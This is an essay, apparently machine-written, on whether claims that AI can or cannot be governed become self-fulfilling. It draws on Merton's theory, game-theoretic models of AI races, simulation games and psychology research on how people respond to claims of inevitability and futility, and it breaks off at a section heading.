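# Claims that AI cannot or can be governed, and how they may make themselves true or false

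## What self-fulfilling claims about governing AI are

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true only because people believe it and act on it. Some claims about whether laws, treaties or agreements among companies can govern artificial intelligence (AI) may be self-fulfilling. If enough officials conclude that no treaty on AI could work, they will not negotiate one, and there will be no treaty. Hopeful claims carry a different risk, because officials who believe the problem is under control may stop monitoring it. Neither result is certain, and some pessimistic claims about AI may be true whether or not people believe them.

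The standard illustration is a bank run. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 with plenty of assets that it could quickly turn into cash. A rumour of insolvency goes round, and depositors line up to take out their savings. No bank can repay all its depositors at once. Each withdrawal therefore leaves less for the people further back, and the lengthening line frightens others into joining it. Within two days the bank has failed and the rumour is true. (Federal deposit insurance later removed most depositors' reason to run.)

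Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" which prompts new behaviour that makes the false idea come true. If the bank in his example had already been insolvent when the rumour began, the rumour would have been true from the start and so not a self-fulfilling prophecy. After the bank closes, the two cases look alike, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closure as proof of having been right.

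Merton's definition builds on a sentence that the sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas published in 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." This sentence, known in sociology as the Thomas theorem, covers any belief that has effects. Merton's idea is narrower, because the effects must also make the belief true. This does not happen in astronomy, where a forecast of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, but it can happen between states. In one of Merton's examples, two nations think war is inevitable, answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and so help to bring the war about.

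The opposite case is the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people believed it and acted on it. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. For example, a forecast of many deaths in an epidemic may frighten people into staying at home, so that fewer die than predicted.

Merton's condition that the belief be false at the start is harder to apply than it looks. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the case of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so Biggs asks instead whether it would have gone home if the police had held back. That test suits AI better, because a rival government may not decide what to do until it sees what others do.

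### The three links

For a claim about governing AI to make itself true, people have to believe it, the belief has to change what they do, and their actions have to move the outcome in the direction the claim predicted. In a self-defeating prophecy, the outcome moves the other way. Biggs describes much the same steps, any of which can fail.

In *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2025) examined more than 1,200 pieces of digital content and argue that the picture of AI as a force on a fixed path is a social construction. Such a collection can show what people say about AI, but not how many readers believed it or what they did next.

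People can sincerely hold a belief that doesn't cause their behaviour. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought them inferior, and that the poor schooling then produced the apparent evidence of inferiority. Biggs doubts that the belief caused the denial of education. It may have been a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Similarly, a government that wants powerful AI for its own reasons may talk about a rival's plans without being influenced by them, and it would carry on if the rival stopped.

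A prediction can change people's behaviour without that behaviour producing the predicted outcome. In the most famous self-fulfilling prophecy in social science, a bank run destroys a solvent bank. This can happen, but at least in its pure form it seems to have been uncommon. Historians have good evidence that runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found scant evidence that runs often destroyed solvent ones. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in fundamental ways. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, did not panic.

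Research on teachers shows a similar gap between what false expectations can do and what they usually do. Researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the others, which put 63 percent of them above the other group's median. But outside experiments, teachers' expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results, which leaves less room for false expectations to fulfil themselves.

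Nobody can assign governments at random to believe in an AI race, so the following sections test each link against other evidence. They also have to allow for partial effects, since a belief may make a treaty somewhat more likely to fail without being the only reason it fails.

### Three kinds of inevitability claim

An inevitability claim is the claim that a technology will be built or will spread no matter what anyone decides. In the AI debate, the term covers at least three claims, which rest on different evidence.

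One such claim is that someone will build AI that surpasses human intelligence. People who make it point to the general momentum of research rather than to a particular builder. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the claim through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who, in the paper's summary, held that AI's overtaking of human intelligence was "not just possible but inevitable". A researcher who accepts this may see no point in refusing to work on such a system. The paper also cites a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and called for state leadership and intervention. There, belief in inevitability led to investment, which can bring a technology closer, as researchers' resignation can.

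Another is the race claim, that if we slow down, a rival will keep going and build the technology anyway. In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, worried that if the United States paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the remark as part of a wider move towards deregulation based on the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies lobby with the same claim. This version is the most susceptible to Merton's loop, because the rival can hear it and respond.

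The remaining claim, that no rule could be enforced, is also a futility claim, meaning a claim that a proposed rule or treaty would have no effect. Published versions tend to be more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) allowed that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, but called this "challenging outside the bounds of the sovereign state". People who think enforcement is difficult but possible have a reason to work on verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, while people who think it is impossible have a reason to stop.

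A person can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. China might build a system if the United States paused alone, but still sign and keep an agreement that bound both countries. Judging whether someone will build a system requires evidence about who has the chips, money and people. Judging the race claim requires evidence about how a particular rival would respond to restraint, and judging the enforcement claim largely requires evidence about whether cheating could be detected.

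All three are pessimistic about control, but a governability verdict (an overall judgement on whether a technology can be governed) can also be optimistic. Either kind may help make itself true or false. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Self-fulfilling | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| **Pessimistic** | "No treaty on AI will hold." Governments spend nothing on ways to check compliance, and the treaty they sign collapses. | "Nobody will rein in the AI companies." Alarmed voters demand rules, and legislators pass them. |
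| **Hopeful** | "The other side will keep to the limit." Each side expects restraint and so shows it, and the limit holds. | "The companies have the risks under control." Inspectors ease off, and control slips. |

The wording of a claim does not determine which column it belongs in. "Nobody will rein in the AI companies" could as easily dishearten voters as alarm them, and it would then belong in the left column. Much depends on what listeners think they can still do.

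A belief can also be self-fulfilling for a time and later prove false. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi's investment scheme in Boston, which had no real business behind it. Ponzi's first agent had signed up seventeen people by January 1920. New money paid the promised returns to earlier investors, who told their friends, and in July about twenty thousand people invested. The belief in high returns was self-fulfilling during those months, until the scheme collapsed and proved it false. Confidence in the control of AI could follow a similar course, seeming well founded until something tests the controls.

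### Technological determinism

Inevitability claims about AI draw on technological determinism, an older family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and society adapts to it. In its most extreme form, claims about a technology could not be self-fulfilling, because people's beliefs would not affect the technology's path. Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" as a criticism.

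In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a more moderate version and proposed a mechanism for it, military–economic adaptationism. States and firms compete for wealth and military strength. A technology that adds to either gives its adopters an advantage. Those who decline it fall behind, and in time they either copy the adopters or lose out to them. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result. The path is hard to resist, but people make choices at every step, and any group can still refuse the technology if it will accept the consequences.

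Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics may both be right at different scales. Within one laboratory or legislature, many decisions about a technology could have gone otherwise. Over long periods and across many societies, competition may eliminate most of the alternatives.

This is probably the best reason to take pessimism about AI seriously without calling it self-fulfilling. If every country that held back would lose ground to its rivals, the race claim would be true whether or not anyone repeated it. But the argument depends on that loss. An agreement that binds all the main competitors reduces it, and a system that its own builders could not control might give them no advantage. Leaders also tend to act before they have lost any ground, on a guess about what rivals will do. Their expectations then help cause the race, and a mistaken guess can have the same effect as a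 correct one.

Within a country, too, citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to ask for a say in whether to have it. Critics have long complained that technological determinism has an antidemocratic slant, and Dotson (2015) extended the complaint to "permissionless innovation", a slogan of Silicon Valley libertarians.

### Where the worry about AI came from

In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. In a paper on such talk, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they named include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. Talk of a race might do harm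 before anyone is seriously racing, by persuading each side that speed must come before caution. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race had some basis, noting that companies were already competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and that governments had announced ambitious national goals. This makes it harder to tell whether the talk itself increases competition. If race talk grows because competition is growing, the two will rise together even if the talk has no effect.

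Later writers put more weight on talk of a race. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, held that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to rush out unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Yet one of the contributors, Verity Harding, accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI and objects only to treating the competition as an arms race. Critics of the framing and those who use it can therefore both expect rivalry, but they disagree over whether it has to make each country give up safety for speed.

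*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes up that question for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, racers cause some of the foreign progress they cite as their reason for hurrying.

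## When expecting a race causes one

A government that expects its rival to race may decide to race too, but it might have raced anyway. The race claim can cause a race only among governments that would hold back if they trusted the other side to do the same. Whether a government would hold back depends on what it could gain by winning and what it could lose by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how these gains and losses affect the decision.

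### A worked example

Suppose two countries must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The scores below are illustrative, not estimates, and higher scores are better. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Let p be the chance, as one country sees it, that its rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. Since p cannot be more than 1, racing is always worth more. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint would race, to get 5 instead of 4. A prediction that these two countries will race is therefore correct whether or not anyone listens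 to it.

Now suppose that racing can lead to a catastrophe, such as the loss of control over an AI system, that lowers each country's payoff by 10. The chance is 20 percent if one country races and 30 percent if both do, so each country's expected loss is 2 or 3, respectively. Racing alone then yields 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. If p is the probability that the other country shows restraint, restraint is worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and racing is worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above one-half. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and racing if it does not.

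In this game a claim can cause the race it predicts. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.4, so both countries hold back. Then people on both sides come to believe that the other will never hold back, and p falls to 0.4. Restraint is now worth 0.4 and racing 0.6, so both race, and each gets −1 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. The claim has this effect only because it moves p below 0.5. If a claim lowered p from 0.9 to 0.6, it would frighten people, but both countries would still hold back.

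Finally, if the chance of catastrophe when both race is 50 percent instead of 30, racing is worth 6p − 3, always one point less than restraint. Even a country that was sure its rival was racing would stay out, because joining in would gain it 2 but add 3 in expected harm. The prediction of a race would therefore be false even if both countries believed it.

| Outcome for one country | No catastrophe | 20% risk if one races, 30% if both | 20% risk if one races, 50% if both |
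|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Better choice | Race | Restrain if p is above 1/2 | Restrain |

A country whose rival is already racing must consider how much danger it would add by racing too. In the assurance game above, joining the race raises the danger by ten percentage points, which is too little to deter the country. If joining added no danger, because one racer was as dangerous as two, neither country would hold back unless p exceeded two-thirds.

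Real governments don't know these numbers, so they act on what they believe the numbers to be. A speech about an AI race can therefore encourage racing in two ways. It can lower p by describing a rival that will never stop. It can also make victory sound more valuable, or disaster less likely, until listeners mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that the rival would hold back then no longer helps, because the listeners would race anyway.

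### Why a public claim moves rivals more than a private one

Suppose an adviser privately tells the American president that China is going to race. Only the president's estimate of p falls. If the president repeats the claim on television, Chinese leaders hear it as well. They already know their own plans, but they learn that Washington expects a race and is therefore more likely to start one, so their estimate falls too. American officials can foresee this, which gives them a further reason for pessimism. Even officials who think the claim is wrong have to consider how people who believe it will act.

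*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) calculates how much extra weight people give a public statement when they want to match each other. In its model, each of a large number of people wants to act in a way that fits the facts and is close to what everyone else does. Each sees one private piece of evidence and one public one. If the two are equally accurate and people care only about the facts, each counts for half. If people care as much about matching others as about the facts, the weight on the public evidence rises to two-thirds. This is rational because the public evidence is as good a guide to the facts as the private evidence and a better guide to what others will do. But any error in the public evidence pushes everyone in the same direction.

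Morris and Shin had central banks and financial markets with many small investors in mind, so their result may not apply to two governments with intelligence services. The effect also depends on how people's choices interact. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a wider class of models and found that people respond more strongly to public information when one person's action makes the same action more attractive to others. An assurance game has this feature, but in the prisoner's dilemma above, both countries race regardless of what anyone announces.

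Small doubts about a rival can also grow into an arms race. In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), each of two states would almost certainly prefer that neither arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. Each also sees a small chance that the other will arm no matter what. A nervous state arms to guard against that chance. Its rival knows this and so has more to fear than the small chance alone, and each state's fear increases the other's until an arms race is certain. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the initial chance is small enough, talk alone can bring the probability of a race close to zero. Public statements can therefore calm rivals as well as frighten them, at least where neither is set on arming.

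### What the formal models of an AI race assume

Several researchers have modelled AI races, and they disagree about which game the competitors are playing. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about risk and reward. Their results show what would follow from certain payoffs, but none of the researchers measured what governments want.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can speed up by taking fewer precautions, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from zero, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

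According to the paper's formulas, two teams at maximum enmity, in a setting where skill can matter as much as cutting corners, face a one-half chance of disaster if no team knows how capable anyone is. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both take full precautions and the danger disappears. If they are still at maximum enmity but know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds.

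Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that every team had already entered the race, so they did not ask whether the teams would rather not race. They also left out enmity above one, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. The lower the enmity, the worse a disaster is compared with defeat, and the less reason a team has to cut corners. A claim that made a rival seem more hostile would therefore raise the danger, even if it predicted nothing about the rival's plans.

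In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat entry into the race as a choice. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal or accelerated pace, and exactly one gets there first. Accelerating alone improves a country's odds of being first, but acceleration by either country exposes both to a shared danger. Suppose that being first is worth 8 more than being second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain is 2. Despite the report's title, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 2. If it lowers the payoff by more, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon call a coordination game.

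In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues examined, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. This follows from their assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none, so a country whose rival is racing has no safety reason to hold back. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

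They also considered a longer contest in which AGI might arrive in any round. Even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, the countries can maintain mutual restraint if careful development brings greater benefits before AGI arrives and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain to carry it out. Announcements that AGI is imminent could therefore weaken restraint even if they don't mention a rival.

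In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They grant their opponents' premises that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to become worthless might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The builders might lose control of the system. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built it.

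Katzke and Futerman add that the more mutual restraint is preferable to a mutual race, the less sure each state needs to be of the other, so imperfect ways of checking on a rival could work. The worked example partly supports this. If the loss from catastrophe is 15 instead of 10, each country restrains once p is above 0.2. But the required trust also depends on what happens to a country that restrains alone, and on the premise of decisive advantage, that country ends up at its rival's mercy. If the loss from catastrophe is again 10, but restraining alone is worth −8 instead of 0 before the risk of catastrophe, p must exceed 0.9. The countries still prefer mutual restraint, so this is still an assurance game, but a little suspicion is enough to start a race.

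One of Katzke and Futerman's illustrations shows how this could happen. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds the system. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction. A state concerned only with its survival would build, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building the system below 10 percent. The decision in this illustration therefore depends on what the United States believes China will do, and China's actual intentions affect it only through that belief.

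Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the possibilities in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, a state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. The deciding variable is how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

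For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they chart, their formulas reproduce the three results of the worked example:

- If a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race whatever they expect.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
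- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage is only 70 percent as large, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When states are unevenly matched, the leading state may pause out of fear of catastrophe while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Trust would not help then, because the trailing state races whatever it expects the leading state to do.

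Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but they think it is growing. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls, a 2023 American executive order on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend has not run in one direction. By their own account, polls and official declarations would matter only if they changed how a government weighs catastrophe against victory, which the paper does not measure.

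Other models have not settled the matter. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment although both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe, and treats the contest as one in which each tries to move first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026), Root found that adding cumulative dangers to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

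### What people did in simulated races

The models assume that states calculate rationally. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behaved in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, all seeking AI that would transform society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Three facilitators pooled their impressions of 43 games, which were held between 2020 and 2024 and totaled nearly 200 hours of play.

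In the games, technology companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When facilitators then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one usually chose to cheat. In almost every game, facilitators also explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

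The players may have acted like people in a prisoner's dilemma because the game put them in one. Its designers built it to resemble a race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. The catastrophe was also imaginary, so it could not harm the players. No one compared groups that had heard different things about their rivals, so the games cannot show that expecting a race caused one.

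They are more informative about timing. Negotiations that began when the technology was almost ready usually failed to satisfy both governments. The facilitators saw the best chances of a good outcome when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous ways to check compliance. If that carries over to real governments, early pessimism about a treaty could do lasting harm, because officials who spend years not negotiating cannot make up the lost time later.

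### What winning would be worth

How much trust two governments need depends partly on the value of winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in 2024 that the United States must keep its lead because, with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). The reasoning is that AI able to do most human work would speed up science and the economy, and the country ahead in both would soon be ahead militarily. If AI also sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

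In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the lead would last. Very advanced AI might help a country defeat a rival that had only today's systems, but not one that was a single step behind. Turning better software into military strength also requires factories and large numbers of weapons. A rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, since AI companies' security in 2025 could not keep out the most capable state hackers. They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. AI may improve its owners' defences, and rapid self-improvement might open a gap before a rival could react.

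But a sudden leap would also make control harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grow extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. They also argue that loss of control is most likely when growth is that fast. Anyone who expects a huge prize for the winner should therefore expect a greater chance that nobody gets it. This weakens the case for racing when others hold back, but it doesn't remove the fear of being the only one to hold back, which a sudden leap makes worse.

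People also disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on this scale. That is evidence of serious concern, but the researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general, so their answers don't show how much danger a government would add by racing, which is what it needs to know.

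Many who favour racing accept that the danger is real and expect technical research to deal with it. They think slowing down would add little safety, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need their help to make later systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A test showing that a system is dangerous also does little good if competition keeps its developer from stopping. And some of the remedies are laws and treaties, which better AI cannot speed up much.

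Their payoff table starts as a prisoner's dilemma, with 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that dominance would last. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing ties with restraint if the rival restrains itself and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival's restraint would still race.

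Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers and note that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's dominance. The second point matters more to their argument than the table suggests. Trust can make a difference only if a country would be worse off racing alone than under mutual restraint. Showing that rivals would catch up only reduces what a country gains by racing alone, so the argument also has to rely on the danger that a country would bring on itself by racing, even if nobody raced against it.

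## How people respond to messages of futility and reassurance

Telling people that something is bound to happen can make them accept it or fight it. Psychologists call the first response rationalisation, in which people find reasons to like, or at least not to mind, what they seem stuck with. The second is reactance, in which people value a freedom more because someone is taking it away. The claim that AI is unstoppable therefore removes some of the pressure for rules if the public rationalises, but may add to that pressure if the public reacts against it.

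Researchers have tested these responses mostly on elections, traffic laws and climate change, so applying the results to AI involves some guesswork.

### Warming to what seems likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, describe two experiments on rationalisation. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections almost exactly. The five versions of the forecast ranged from a win for Al Gore, by 51 percent to 43, through a tie, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be.

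Party supporters' views shifted in favour of whichever result they expected. Republicans viewed a Gore presidency more positively when the forecast favoured Gore, and Democrats viewed it less positively as his chances fell. Democrats also warmed slightly to Bush, though that shift fell just short of statistical significance. The views of people with no party did not change detectably. This counts against the simpler explanation that people were following the crowd, since those with no party should be the easiest to sway.

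The shifts were small compared with the effect of party loyalty. According to the paper's statistics, the forecast accounts for roughly 4 to 6 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors leave unexplained, while party accounts for about 40 percent.

A forecast of votes also tells people what their neighbours think, and that alone could change their minds. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students objected less to a large rise when it was likely, and liked a large cut less when it was unlikely. Small changes produced no such pattern, presumably because students had little to come to terms with. Students preferred cuts to rises throughout.

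For AI, this suggests that claims of inevitability would soften opposition most among people who care about the result, though many of them would still be opposed. The evidence is also only about feelings. Students were not offered a petition against the fee rise, and a student who had come to accept the rise might still have signed one.

### When a small chance provokes resistance

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) found that people's response to a restriction depended on whether it was certain. This counts against a conclusion that the tuition experiment, a decade earlier, might suggest, that a proposed ban would win people over as it became likelier. The 76 undergraduates in the 2012 study all read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided on lower limits,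 which would definitely take effect. The rest read that the limits would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely.

Students told that the limit was certain liked the idea more than the control group did, and students told that it was probable liked it less. Both effects came from frequent drivers and were about equally strong (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither effect.

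Laurin and colleagues had 258 American adults read about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the American ban was certain, readers said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When officials might still reject it, readers said that it mattered more, even if the chance of rejection was small. Those who read about India showed no such shift. This counts against the explanation that a law that is certain to take effect simply looks wiser because nobody seems to oppose it, since readers could have drawn that conclusion about either country's ban.

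If this carries over to AI, "nobody can stop it" and "it will almost certainly happen" could have opposite effects on the same audience. A speaker who wants people to resign themselves has to leave them no doubt about the outcome, and a visible fight over a bill would create doubt.

These findings call for caution, partly because the groups averaged only about 25 people in one experiment and 32 in the other, few enough for chance to distort the results. The findings also seem to conflict with the tuition experiment, in which an 80 percent chance of a higher bill was enough to make students mind it less. People may treat a higher bill as a misfortune and a ban as an intrusion, but neither paper tests this. Laurin and colleagues accept that some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, however certain they were, and that perceived certainty may matter more than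 actual certainty.

*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they lacked the mental capacity to dwell on it. Although the spread of AI is not a ban, people who expect to lose their work or their say in the matter may experience it as one, and this may depend on whether somebody points out the loss.

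### Before and after a change takes effect

Kristin Laurin then looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory. The three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compare attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the designs. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before.

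In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Those who answered again after the law took effect lowered their estimates, as if it had never covered much of their smoking, while those who answered again just before it took effect did not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* gives that sample size and also describes the final study, of 621 Americans around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. It reports that they were nearly twice as likely to express a more positive attitude to Trump's presidency after the inauguration as before it. Even people who had wanted another candidate, or who thought Trump performed badly on the day, tended to become slightly more positive.

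Laurin concluded that polls taken before a policy begins overstate how much people will oppose it afterwards. So people might come to accept a law restricting a powerful AI system once it is in force, just as they might come to accept the system itself once it is in use.

Rising approval does not always mean that people are rationalising. After the United Kingdom banned flavoured cigarettes, approval rose among both smokers and ex-smokers, according to *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK*. It rose most among ex-smokers, who had the least reason to rationalise the ban. They may have found that it helped them avoid a relapse.

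Some people never accept an outcome they opposed. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* reports that after Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, Republicans became less confident that officials had counted votes as intended, while Democrats became more confident. Many Republicans did not regard the result as settled, which would fit the experiments on uncertain restrictions. But one could easily say that any outcome people resisted must have seemed uncertain to them, so this case adds little support to the theory.

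Rationalisation research draws on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with what they have done, and ease it by changing the beliefs. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their failure to replicate one of the theory's major experimental set-ups. They do not think this disproves the theory. The failure does not bear directly on the experiments about speed limits or tuition, but it is a reason not to treat rationalisation as a law of human nature.

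### Fatalism about the climate

Climate researchers have studied a belief closer to a futility claim, that a problem is too big for anyone's efforts to matter. *Climate change helplessness and the (de)moralization of individual energy behavior* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017) examined how this belief affects people's energy use. According to ScienceBlog's account of the research, people who felt helpless were less likely to bother with small energy savings and used more energy.

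This supports the idea that fatalism can change behaviour as well as mood. But while a household can turn down its own thermostat, most people can influence AI only through politics, by voting, complaining or organising, and a message may affect political support differently from private effort. Researchers who tested climate messages reported in Scientific American that gloomy ones left support for climate policy unchanged but reduced the effort people put into a task that planted trees. They found no message that spurred every kind of action.

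There is better evidence on the effect of telling people that a policy works, the reverse of a futility claim. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, a survey experiment on policies for alcohol, tobacco and food, found that evidence of effectiveness raised acceptability by only three to five percentage points. Most participants still said that the policy would fail after reading the evidence. This gives reason to doubt that calling a rule useless will destroy its support, even though surveys show that people who think a policy is effective are much more likely to find it acceptable.

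One explanation is that people decide whether they like a policy and then judge its effectiveness to match. Some people who call an AI treaty unenforceable may likewise do so because they don't want one. Better ways of checking compliance would not win them over, and the futility claim would not have turned them against the treaty. A futility claim could still do more damage than a hopeful message does good, since the experiment tested only hopeful messages.

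### News of progress

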